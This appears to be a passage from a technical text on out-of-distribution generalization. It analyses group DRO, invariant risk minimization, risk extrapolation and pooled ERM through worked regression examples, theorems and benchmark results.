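Group DRO needs a reliable measure of which group is doing worst, as Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter student model to imitate three specialist teachers, for mathematics, code and following instructions. At each step, they used a few answers to estimate the loss in each domain, which measured the distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's.

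Under plain group DRO, the domain with the highest loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. On more than half of the steps without a spike, the highest loss exceeded the second highest by less than one standard deviation of the noise, so the algorithm was often responding to chance.

A temporary spike did lasting damage. With group DRO's exponential updates and a step size of $\eta$, the weights of two domains that start out equal satisfy, after $s$ steps,

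$$\ln\frac{q_1}{q_2} = \eta\sum_{t \le s}\big(\ell_{1,t} - \ell_{2,t}\big).$$

A single large loss stays in this sum permanently. When the code loss briefly rose to about 30 times its usual level, the weight of code increased from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until training ended, even though code was no longer the worst domain.

Using the raw distances as losses also caused a problem of scale. Code eventually received the whole training budget because its distances were naturally larger, and instruction following received almost no protection even though it had declined the most from its own best level. This is again the difference between risk and regret, but here nobody knows the lowest attainable loss, against which regret is measured.

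Chen and colleagues keep the worst-case objective but make three changes. They limit how far the weights can move when the differences are within the noise, cap the influence of any single observation, and define the worst domain as the one that has declined most from its own best level. Their method ranked first on most of six benchmarks, which cover the three domains and so measure separate capabilities. Like the practical regret estimator in Keys and Chests, the new definition uses the best past result as the standard, and it has the same weakness. A domain the student has never learned cannot decline, so this rule gives it no extra protection.

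## Environments absent from training

Worst-case objectives, reweighting and level replay all need the rare environment to appear in training at least occasionally. They can multiply a share of 1 percent by ten or fifty, but they can't increase a share of zero. When the share $w(e)$ is zero, the bound $A/w(e)$ on the risk in that environment is infinite. Held-out records from the same pool can't reveal the failure, because none of them come from the missing environment.

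### Training at β = 10 and β = 20

Arjovsky shows how large such a failure can be with the earlier example in which one input is a cause of the label and the other an effect of it:

$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = \beta Y + \eta .$$

Here $X_1$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent standard normal variables. The two training environments have $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$, and a test environment has $\beta = -200$.

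A predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ misses the label by $(1-a-b\beta)X_1 + (1-b\beta)\varepsilon - b\eta$, so its risk is

$$R_\beta = (1-a-b\beta)^2 + (1-b\beta)^2 + b^2 .$$

With equal amounts of data from the two training environments, the best $a$ for a given $b$ is $1-15b$, since 15 is the mean of $\beta$. The average risk is then $1 - 30b + 276b^2$, which is lowest at $b = 15/276$.

| Predictor | Coefficient of $X_1$ | Coefficient of $X_2$ | Risk, β = 10 | Risk, β = 20 | Risk, β = −200 |
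|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.18 | 0.054 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 277 |
| Lowest maximum training risk | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 332 |
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pooled predictor has an average training risk of about 0.18, less than a fifth of the risk of using $X_1$ alone. It relies on $X_2$ because, when $\beta$ is large, dividing $X_2$ by $\beta$ gives an almost exact copy of the label. At $\beta = -200$, this reliance gives predictions the wrong sign and raises the risk far above 2, the risk of always predicting zero. The pooled predictor still has lower risk than $X_1$ alone for every $\beta$ between about 3.8 and 29.6, so there is reason to prefer $X_1$ only if $\beta$ is expected to fall outside that range.

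A small share of training data from the missing environment would greatly reduce the risk there. If one training example in a thousand came from $\beta = -200$, pooled least squares would have a risk of 161 in that environment instead of 277. At 1 percent the risk would be 17. At 7 percent the mean of $\beta$ would be zero, and pooled least squares would drop $X_2$ without any special method.

A small share doesn't always help, however. With the coloured digits, it had no effect on the best pooled classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) points out that ERM learns to use colour if nearly all the training data come from environments where colour predicts the label well, even when the data cover every possible intervention on the inputs.

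### Why worst-case training gives the same kind of answer

The second row of the table shows the predictor that group DRO aims for, which does even worse than pooled least squares at $\beta = -200$. Arjovsky and colleagues explain this with a short proof that minimizing the largest training risk amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the training risks.

Write the worst-case problem as minimizing a number $t$ subject to $R_e(f) \le t$ for every training environment. The Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda_e \ge 0$, is

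$$t + \sum_e \lambda_e\,\big(R_e(f) - t\big).$$

At a solution, the derivative with respect to $t$ is zero, so the multipliers add up to 1. The derivative with respect to the parameters of $f$ is also zero, so $\sum_e \lambda_e \nabla R_e(f) = 0$, which means $f$ is a stationary point of the average risk with weights $\lambda_e$. The maximin objective subtracts a fixed baseline from each environment's risk, which does not change this argument.

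The proof requires differentiable risks and some regularity conditions, and a stationary point is certain to be a minimum only if the risks are convex. Linear regression satisfies all of these conditions. In the example, the worst-case solution is the least-squares solution with 67 percent of the weight on $\beta = 10$ and 33 percent on $\beta = 20$.

No non-negative weighting of the training environments makes $X_1$ the minimizer of the average risk. At $a=1$ and $b=0$, the derivative of $R_\beta$ with respect to $b$ is $-2\beta$, which is negative in both environments. Adding a little of $X_2$ therefore lowers both risks and any weighted average of them. $X_1$ can minimize a weighted average only if positive and negative values of $\beta$ cancel, and the training data contain no negative ones.

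### Interpolation and extrapolation

Group DRO's protection against mixtures of the training environments is a form of interpolation. In this example, it also covers environments between them, because for a fixed predictor $R_\beta$ is a convex quadratic in $\beta$ and is therefore largest at one end of the interval from 10 to 20. Extrapolation means protection beyond the training environments and their mixtures. It requires using the differences among the training environments as evidence of how much others might differ.

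Risk extrapolation does this by allowing negative weights. In its minimax form, it minimizes

$$\max_{\lambda} \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f), \qquad \sum_e \lambda_e = 1, \quad \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero for group DRO and negative for risk extrapolation. With two environments and $\lambda_{\min} = -0.1$, the worse environment gets a weight of 1.1 and the better one $-0.1$. The objective is then the larger risk plus a tenth of the gap between the two. Training may therefore raise the risk in the better environment just to narrow the gap, on the theory that a predictor whose risk hardly changes across the training environments will also change little beyond them.

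The extrapolated environment may be impossible. Weights of 1.1 on $\beta = 10$ and $-0.1$ on $\beta = 20$ describe a population in which $\beta$ has mean 9 and $\beta^2$ has mean 70, but the mean of $\beta^2$ can't be less than $9^2 = 81$. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that negative weights can imply negative probabilities. In practice they prefer a simpler version, V-REx, which minimizes the sum of the training risks plus a constant times their variance.

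With only these two training environments, risk extrapolation doesn't find $X_1$. The worst-case predictor in the table has equal risks in both, and no predictor with equal risks does better, so risk extrapolation selects it too.

A third environment changes the answer. The risk of a fixed predictor with $b \ne 0$ is quadratic in $\beta$, so it can take the same value at no more than two points. Requiring equal risks at $\beta = 10$, 20 and 30 therefore forces $b = 0$, and the best remaining predictor is $X_1$. Krueger and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models, equal risks identify the causes of the label if the environments include three distinct interventions on each input, where an intervention fixes that input at a constant.

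Like EQRM with $\alpha$ close to 1, the method works poorly when some environments are much noisier than others.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a stable relation between inputs and label instead of equal risks. Its predictor has two parts: a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues propose to

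$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every training environment } e .$$

The constraint requires a single classifier to be the best possible one, given the features, in every training environment. For squared error, this means that the expected label for given features is the same in all of these environments.

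In the example, the feature $X_1$ passes because the best prediction from it is $X_1$ itself for every $\beta$. $X_2$ fails because its best coefficient is about 0.10 at $\beta = 10$ and 0.05 at $\beta = 20$. Using both without restriction also fails, because their best coefficients depend on $\beta$.

The link to causation explains why such a rule might hold in new environments. Arjovsky and colleagues consider environments that may differ by any intervention that preserves the average relation between the label and its direct causes. They show that a predictor is invariant across all such environments exactly when it uses only those direct causes, and exactly when it has the lowest worst-case risk. If only some of these interventions can occur, other predictors may be invariant too.

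The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate minimization in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1} R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 .$$

For squared error, the penalty is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a common factor cannot lower the risk in any environment. This condition is much easier to satisfy than the original constraint.

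Arjovsky writes that IRM, trained at $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$, yields predictors that work well for every $\beta$. The algebra gives a less favourable result. A linear predictor passes the scaling test at $\beta$ if

$$a(1-a) - b^2 + 2b(1-a)\beta - 2b^2\beta^2 = 0 .$$

At $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$, the only predictors that satisfy this are zero, $X_1$, and roughly $-0.80X_1 + 0.060X_2$. The last has training risks of 1.60 and 0.40, which average exactly 1, the same as for $X_1$. It also satisfies the original constraint, because all the variables are normal. It therefore ties with $X_1$ under IRM's objective, and with slightly more weight on $\beta = 20$ it would score better than $X_1$, even though its risk at $\beta = -200$ is 358. Adding a third value of $\beta$ again rules out everything but $b=0$.

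This doesn't contradict the theorem behind IRM, which requires more environments. For linear representations of rank $r$ on $d$ inputs, the number of sufficiently different environments must exceed $d - r + d/r$, which is 3 when $d = 2$ and $r = 1$. Random halves of one dataset don't count as different, since they follow the same distribution.

### Results on the coloured digits

The best-known evidence for invariant methods comes from training on two of the coloured-digit environments and testing on the third, where colour is misleading. Krueger and colleagues reported test accuracies of 17.1 percent for ERM, 22.3 percent for group DRO, 66.9 percent for IRM and 68.7 percent for V-REx. A classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75 percent.

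These scores show that the penalties can make a network ignore colour if they are set correctly. Krueger and colleagues reused settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen with the help of the test environment. When Krueger and colleagues ran the benchmark suite of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz without using the test environment to choose settings, ERM, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52 percent on the coloured digits.

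Settings matter even more when the inputs also change. Krueger and colleagues made three variants in which the training environments differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades, and tried 340 random settings for each level of imbalance. With strong imbalance, V-REx beat guessing in 2 to 24 percent of trials, depending on the variant, and IRM never did. V-REx has an advantage here because it penalizes any difference in risk between environments, whereas IRM does not penalize changes in the inputs that leave the label's dependence on them intact.

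### How many environments IRM needs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a classification model with two kinds of normally distributed features. The invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment. The $d_e$ environmental features have a mean of $y\mu_e$, where $y$ is the label, 1 or $-1$, and $\mu_e$ changes between environments. The learner has unlimited data from $E$ environments.

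If the input is a linear function of these features, the outcome depends on whether the number of training environments, $E$, exceeds the number of environmental features, $d_e$. When $E > d_e$, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only invariant features, barring degenerate cases. When $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training risk, so IRM selects it instead.

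Suppose two environmental features have means $(1,0)$ in one training environment and $(0,1)$ in another, with equal variances. Each feature predicts the label in one environment and is useless in the other, so neither is invariant. Their sum predicts the label equally well in both, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. In a new environment with mean $(-1,-1)$, the sum points to the wrong label. In general, finding such a combination means solving $E$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns, which is possible when $d_e \geq E$.

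Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, a predictor that uses only environmental features satisfies the constraint and makes fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor. A photograph may have hundreds of features that vary with place, camera and season, and few datasets have that many distinct environments. Their count of the environments needed is for classification and doesn't carry over exactly to the regression above, where two environments were not enough even for a single environmental input.

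### The nonlinear failure theorem

Adding environments helps in the linear case because each one removes some of the remaining solutions. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this reasoning breaks down when the representation can be any nonlinear function. Their proof constructs a predictor that follows two different rules:

1. Draw a ball around each place where the environmental features of the training data concentrate, large enough to hold almost all the examples there.
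2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, use all the features, exactly as ERM would.

In many dimensions, normally distributed data lie at a nearly constant distance from their mean, so the balls miss hardly any training examples. The share outside is at most

$$p = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. With 1,000 environmental features and $\epsilon = 1.5$, this is about 3 in 100 trillion. IRM's penalty shrinks with $p^2$, so no realistic sample could distinguish this predictor from the truly invariant one. Yet a test environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means lies almost entirely outside the balls, and there the predictor behaves like ERM. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, it gets nearly every case wrong.

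Like the theorem on goal misgeneralization, this is an existence result. It shows that a low value of IRM's objective can't guarantee good predictions in distant environments, but it doesn't show that training would find such an odd two-part rule. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction also depends on environments that barely overlap. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the guarantee would hold if the training environments covered the whole range of possible ones, but they would then expect ERM or group DRO to do just as well.

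### When IRM prefers a worse predictor

Kamath and colleagues found a failure with unlimited data and only two inputs, each equal to 1 or $-1$. The first input matches the label 90 percent of the time in every environment. The second matches it 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 75 percent in the other and 10 percent at test time. The table gives half the mean squared error.

| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
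|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, scaling test only | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The original constraint leads to the right predictor, which uses only the first input. The scaling test, which IRMv1 approximates, also allows a predictor that relies more on the second input than ERM does. That predictor has a lower training loss than the right one, so the method selects it. Strengthening the penalty makes the outcome worse, and adding more environments in which the second input matches the label more than 72 percent of the time does not fix it.

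The harm in this case is limited to the predictors' confidence. All three give the same yes-or-no answers because the first input always determines the sign. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM. On the original proportions, it clearly beat ERM.

IRM's original constraint can also select a poor predictor. Kamath and colleagues describe a set of environments with two invariant predictors. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the other's loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. If training covers only environments where the second does better, IRM selects it, although its worst-case loss is higher. The gap is small, but the example shows that a stable relation between features and label doesn't imply a stable loss.

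With limited data, sampling noise makes every relation differ slightly between environments, so the exact constraint may leave no useful predictor. In one calculation, Kamath and colleagues changed the proportions in three environments by at most half a percentage point, and the only predictor that then passed the exact scaling test was the one that always outputs zero.

### Some assumption is unavoidable

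Defenders of invariant methods can reply that no method could pass the tests IRM fails without assumptions about the missing environments. Arjovsky calls the problem unsolvable without assumptions. In the example, if a new environment had $Y = -X_1 + \varepsilon$, the predictor $X_1$ would have a risk of 5 there, worse than always predicting zero. The data from $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$ do not rule out such an environment, so $X_1$ is the safe choice only if its effect on the label stays fixed while $\beta$ changes.

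This is a good answer to anyone who demands a guarantee for arbitrary environments, but a weaker one to Rosenfeld and colleagues. They argue that minimizing the IRM objective can fail to find the invariance even in their model, which contains exactly the kind that IRM assumes.

Kamath and colleagues state the needed assumption more precisely. Suppose a parameter, such as $\beta$, determines each environment's distribution. If the distribution only changes continuously with the parameter, invariance over a whole interval of training values may still fail outside it, because the distribution can start to change in a new way there. If the dependence is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, its behaviour on a small interval determines it everywhere. If there are also finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two environments are enough for the original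 constraint to identify every invariant predictor. The proofs for the scaling test and for problems with continuous inputs need a whole range of environments. The $\beta$ example has continuous inputs, which is why two predictors can tie there.

An analytic dependence is plausible when one known mechanism varies, such as the friction of a simulated floor. It is much harder to defend when the environments are two hospitals, which may use different machines, admit different patients and record diagnoses under different rules.

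### More varied training environments

If the right structure is unknown, another approach is to collect training environments that differ more. In the $\beta$ example, this helps even ordinary least squares. Training on $\beta = -5$ and 35 instead of 10 and 20 keeps the mean at 15, but the coefficient of $X_1$ rises from 0.18 to 0.78, the coefficient of $X_2$ falls from 0.054 to 0.015, and the risk at $\beta = -200$ drops from 277 to 25. With the wider spread, $X_2$ predicts the label less reliably across the pooled data, so least squares gives it less weight.

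Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that this holds generally and helps explain why ERM often matches methods designed for new environments. They tested it on coloured digits with two pairs of training environments. Colour disagrees with the label 10 and 20 percent of the time in the narrow pair, and 10 and 50 percent in the wide pair. The table shows accuracy in an unseen environment where colour disagrees with the label 90 percent of the time.

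| Method | Narrow pair | Wide pair |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| V-REx | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| ERM on grey images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

ERM improved by 21 points, but fell from 83.6 to 76.3 percent in the first training environment, where colour is most useful. IRM did worse than ERM with the narrow pair and better with the wide one. A second version of IRM reached 42.8 percent with the narrow pair, but only about 58 percent in the training environments.

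For ERM, however, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variation between environments. Once pooled, environments with disagreement rates of 10 and 50 percent provide the same data as two environments with a rate of 30 percent. The change for ERM is that colour became less reliable on average than shape.

The regression experiment has the same problem. It compares three training environments with 30, but the noise in the spurious input also grows, from an average variance of 2 to 15.5. Pooled least squares gives that input a coefficient of 1/3 with three environments and 0.06 with 30. If all 30 environments were identical, with the highest noise level, the coefficient would be 0.03, even closer to the correct value of zero.

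The theory doesn't settle the matter either. Zheng and Teng assume that the distributions of any two of $E$ training environments differ by at most $\alpha$, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and that $\alpha \le \ln((E-1)/2)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, they then bound the share of environments where a predictor is far from the correct rule by

$$1 - \frac{\alpha + \ln 2}{\ln(E-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2E}} .$$

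The bound improves as $\alpha$ grows, which Zheng and Teng interpret as a benefit of larger shifts. But $\alpha$ is only an upper limit on the differences between environments, so nearly identical environments also satisfy the assumption with the largest permitted $\alpha$. The bound is also meant to hold for any predictor, even a constant one, which can't be right. A separate proof that ERM finds the invariant predictor assumes a fixed linear causal relation without confounders or mediators, and they concede that few real datasets satisfy this.

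The useful variation may also be within environments, in a few examples where the spurious feature disagrees with the label. An environment's average risk hardly reflects these examples, so a penalty based on averages can miss them. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives difficult examples more weight within each environment and computes an IRM-type penalty from the same weighted losses. In the paper's hardest simulation, the spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9 percent of the time in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but at most 20 percent at test. Worst-group accuracy was 68.4 percent, compared with 60.5 percent when the weights affected only the prediction loss. The method still needs some examples that contradict the spurious feature, and these made up only one in a thousand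 examples in the first training environment.

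## When pooled empirical risk minimization is the best choice

Under some conditions, no other method does better than pooled ERM, which needs only the pooled examples. Each alternative needs more information. Group DRO requires a label for the environment each example came from, invariance penalties require several environments that differ in the right way, and a predictor that uses metadata requires that metadata for every new case.

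### Three conditions for optimality

As the data from one unknown distribution grow without limit, no algorithm that assumes nothing about the distribution generalizes better than ERM. Arjovsky applies this classical result to whole environments. ERM is then the best method for new environments if three conditions hold:

1. Test environments come from the same meta-distribution as training environments.
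2. The goal is a low average risk over that meta-distribution.
3. The learner knows nothing else about the environments.

In the earlier examples, the first condition fails because the model is tested at $\beta = -200$ after training at $\beta = 10$ and $20$, the second because every hospital must meet a minimum standard, and the third because we know that environments differ only in $\beta$.

Even when all three conditions hold, the best version of ERM may be one that weights environments equally, because a hospital's share of the records may not match its probability under the meta-distribution. Pooled and equally weighted ERM target the same average only if the amount of data from an environment is unrelated to the kind of environment it is.

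The result also assumes that the family of predictors stays fixed as the amount of data grows. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a counterexample for models that grow with the data. It constructs problems with $m$ examples, $6m$ parameters and no shift between training and test. With probability at least one half, every solution whose training loss is within about $m^{-3/2}$ of the minimum has an excess risk that does not shrink as $m$ grows. A single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example once, avoids the failure on convex problems of this kind.

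### How fast the average improves

In *Finding lost DG*, Li and colleagues bound the gap between the average risk of ERM's predictor and the lowest average risk in its family. With $E$ training environments and $m$ examples from each, the gap for typical families is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mE}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{E}} .$$

Ignoring constants, the two terms are 0.006 and 0.2 for 25 hospitals with 1,000 records each. Collecting ten times as many records from the same hospitals would lower their sum only from 0.206 to 0.202. Spreading the original 25,000 records over 100 hospitals would lower it to 0.106.

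The bound holds however the environments differ, including under posterior drift. But it compares ERM only with the single predictor that does best on average, which may do very badly in a rare environment.

In a follow-up involving three of the same researchers, *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022) examine whether another method could learn faster. They prove that for any algorithm there is some covariate-shift problem on which the gap is at least of the same order. Their proof combines two extreme cases. In one, all environments are identical, so the learner has $mE$ ordinary examples. In the other, each environment repeats a single example, so the learner has only $E$ different examples, however large $m$ is.

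The lower bound only rules out a method that is substantially better than ERM on every problem. A method that exploits what real hospitals have in common could still beat ERM on real data, since no real hospital admits the same patient a thousand times. Wang, Wu and Zhang also prove a lower bound that applies to any algorithm. They argue that specialized methods fail to beat ERM on standard benchmarks because there are too few training environments.

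The number of environments matters much less in one case that Gouk and colleagues analyse. Suppose the label follows the same rule everywhere and no example is more than $\rho$ times as likely in one environment as in another. The risk in any environment is then at most $\rho$ times the risk in any other, and so at most $\rho$ times the average. With $\rho = 3$, an average error of 1 percent guarantees an error of at most 3 percent in every environment, however rare. If the family contains the true rule, enough data from a single environment will do. The condition on $\rho$ is strict, however, and fails if some kind of patient appears in only one hospital.

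### Tuning for the average and for the worst case

Li and colleagues' suggestion that whatever works well for the average should also work for the worst case rests on a looser form of Cantelli's inequality. For a loss between 0 and 1, the variance of the risk cannot exceed its mean, so they replace the variance with $A$, an upper bound on the mean. If $A$ is valid, then with probability at least $1-\kappa$ a new environment satisfies

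$$R_e(f) \le A + \sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,A} .$$

The right side increases with $A$, so the amount of regularization that minimizes the bound on the average also minimizes the bound on the worst case.

This describes the bounds, not the risks. Replacing the variance removes the only quantity that could distinguish a predictor with even errors from one with uneven errors. In the example from Dwork and colleagues, the first classifier has average and worst-case errors of 0.3, while the second has an average error of 0.25 and a worst-case error of 0.5. With $\kappa = 0.1$, their bounds are 1.94 and 1.75, so the second has the lower bound despite its higher worst-case error. Both bounds exceed 1, so neither limits an error rate.

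Li and colleagues also tested their suggestion on actual errors. They trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained image network, using six benchmarks and holding out one environment at a time. The regularization strength that worked best for the worst held-out environment was very similar to the one that worked best on average. This is useful evidence about one hyperparameter of one type of model, but the experiment did not compare minimizing average risk with other training objectives.

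Their detailed results also contain an exception. They compared choosing the regularization strength by accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments with choosing it by accuracy on a whole environment left out of training. The table shows two of the results. Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

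| Benchmark | Validation data | Average accuracy | Worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita, larger network | Held-out examples | 38.8% | 32.4% |
| Terra Incognita, larger network | Held-out environments | 45.4% | 39.9% |
| PACS, smaller network | Held-out examples | 71.6% | 46.4% |
| PACS, smaller network | Held-out environments | 73.0% | 44.1% |

On Terra Incognita, the choice that raised average accuracy also raised worst-case accuracy. On PACS, it raised the average by 1.4 points but lowered accuracy on sketches, the worst style, by 2.3 points. Holding out whole environments is still the better way to tune for new ones, since it estimates the right average, but anyone who cares about the worst environment should measure accuracy there separately.

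### An online game

Arjovsky's conditions assume that environments arrive at random. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, let an adversary choose them. Each round of their game has three steps:

1. The player chooses a predictor $f_t$.
2. The adversary chooses a mixture of environments from a fixed set.
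3. The player suffers the risk $R_t(f_t)$ on that mixture and can use what it reveals in later rounds.

After $T$ rounds, the player's regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T R_t(f_t) - \min_f \sum_{t=1}^T R_t(f) .$$

Regret here means total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed predictor in hindsight. Elsewhere in this subject, regret compares a predictor with the best predictor for each environment, which is a much harder standard.

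In this game, ERM means choosing the predictor with the lowest total risk over all earlier rounds. For strongly convex losses, such as squared error in the regression, its regret grows no faster than $\log T$ even against an adversary, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee slower growth when the environments conflict.

They also consider an adversary who can give some environments negative weight, as in risk extrapolation. If that adversary reacts to the player's choices, no algorithm can guarantee that regret per round will shrink. If the adversary must fix all its choices in advance, the best possible growth rate for total regret is $\sqrt T$. A version of ERM that adds random noise to its objective attains this rate, but only if it can solve optimization problems that are computationally hard in general.

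These guarantees say little about a single rare environment, as the regression with coefficients of 1 and $-4$ shows. Suppose that the adversary picks one environment per round, with coefficient $\eta_t$, and that the player always sets $a = 1$. ERM's coefficient $b_t$ is then the mean of the coefficients from earlier rounds. Its excess risk in round $t$ is $(\eta_t - b_t)^2$, but the round adds only

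$$\frac{(\eta_t - b_t)^2}{t}$$

to the regret. If the player starts at $b = 1$ and the first 99 rounds are common, a rare environment in round 100 produces an excess risk of 25 and adds just 0.25 to the regret. The best fixed predictor in hindsight has $b = 0.95$ and an excess risk of 24.5 in that round, so it would have done almost as badly.

Rosenfeld and colleagues accept this consequence. They allow a learner to suffer preventable loss in some rounds as long as its regret per round falls. They offer the game as a supplement to worst-case analysis, which they consider suitable for safety-critical uses. Their objection to worst-case training is that nature seldom acts as an adversary. They argue that a player who keeps meeting the same distribution should adapt to it instead of repeating the most cautious choice.

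ERM adapts slowly, though, because it gives every past round the same weight. If only rare rounds followed 100 common ones, the coefficient would take another 100 rounds to reach $-1.5$, where the excess risk is still 6.25.

### When pooling helps the rare environment

A pooled model can also predict better in a rare environment than a model trained only on that environment's data. Suppose an input $x$ is either 1 or $-1$, and the label is a coefficient times $x$, plus noise of variance 1. The dataset has 990 examples from a common environment and 10 from a rare one, and the coefficient differs by $\Delta$ between the two environments.

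Estimating the rare coefficient from the 10 rare examples alone gives a variance of $1/10$, which is also the expected excess risk. Pooled least squares uses all 1,000 examples, which reduces the variance to 0.001, but its estimate is centred on a weighted average of the two coefficients. This average differs from the rare coefficient by $0.99\Delta$, so the expected excess risk in the rare environment is $(0.99\Delta)^2 + 0.001$.

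| Difference between coefficients, $\Delta$ | Rare excess risk, separate model | Rare excess risk, pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 24.5 |

Pooling wins if the difference is below about 0.32. More generally, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, $n_r$ rare examples and $n_c$ common ones, it wins when

$$\Delta^2 < \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_r} + \frac{1}{n_c}\right).$$

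The right side is the variance of the difference between two separate estimates. Pooling therefore helps the rare environment exactly when the true difference is smaller than the standard error of the estimated difference. The choice is difficult in practice because a difference near the break-even point is too small to detect reliably. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would lower the break-even difference to about 0.1.

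A weighted average of the two separate estimates can have lower expected excess risk than either pooling or separation. If $\Delta = 0.3$, the best average gives the rare environment's estimate a weight of 48 percent and has an expected excess risk of 0.048, about half that of either alternative. The best weight depends on $\Delta$, which is unknown, but we can use data from many environments to estimate how large such differences usually are.

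*CTRL Your Shift* (Jain, Bansak and colleagues, 2025) compares pooled and separate models on real and synthetic data. The real data cover asylum seekers whom Switzerland assigned to its 26 cantons, and the models predict whether each person finds work within two years. In the synthetic data, local rules make up 70 percent of the formula for each outcome's probability. The table gives the mean squared error in the smallest third of locations for four types of model. BART is a Bayesian method that adds up many small decision trees.

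| Data and training | Linear regression | Decision tree | Random forest | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss, pooled | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.095 | 0.096 |
| Swiss, separate | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.102 | 0.108 |
| Synthetic, pooled | 0.227 | 0.249 | 0.228 | 0.230 |
| Synthetic, separate | 0.164 | 0.269 | 0.212 | 0.188 |

On the Swiss data, pooling was better in small cantons for every type of model, but only modestly. On the synthetic data, where local differences are large by design, separate models did better in three of four cases. The exception was the single decision tree, which probably needs more data than a small location has.

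Jain and colleagues propose their own compromise, CTRL, which starts with a pooled model and adds a correction learned from a cluster of similar locations. In the small synthetic locations, it had a lower error than both pooled and separate models for all four types. On the Swiss data, pooling was a better starting point than separation, and the correction added a little more. Of the people whom a random forest ranked in the top fifth for the canton where they lived, 39.4 percent found work under the pooled model's ranking, 37.5 percent under the separate models' and 40.1 percent under CTRL's.

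### Benchmarks

Much of the evidence for ERM comes from tests on environments absent from training. On DomainBed, a suite of such tests that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in 2020, carefully tuned ERM outperformed the previous state of the art on average, and no algorithm in the suite beat it by more than 1 percent. ERM++, which Teterwak and colleagues published in 2025, adds further tuning to ERM and outperformed all recent specialized methods on the same suite. Zhu and colleagues cite both results as evidence that pooling is hard to beat.

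A more recent comparison is less favourable to ERM. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several types of input, such as video and sound. They used the same data splits and tuning procedure for all methods, and concluded that specialized methods offer only marginal improvements. The table shows mean accuracy in new environments. Its last column gives the accuracy of networks trained on data from the test environment.

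| Task | ERM | Best specialized method | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 67.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Some of the 1 to 8 point gains over ERM are more than marginal. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the scores exaggerates the gains but can't fully explain them, because three of the methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) had a higher mean accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of dataset and input types.

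Two of those three, MOOSA and CMRF, change how a network combines video, sound and other inputs. They aren't designed to balance environments, so they don't challenge pooling itself. JAT does address environments, by training the network to make its internal features uninformative about where an example came from. It gained between 0.5 and 4.1 points.

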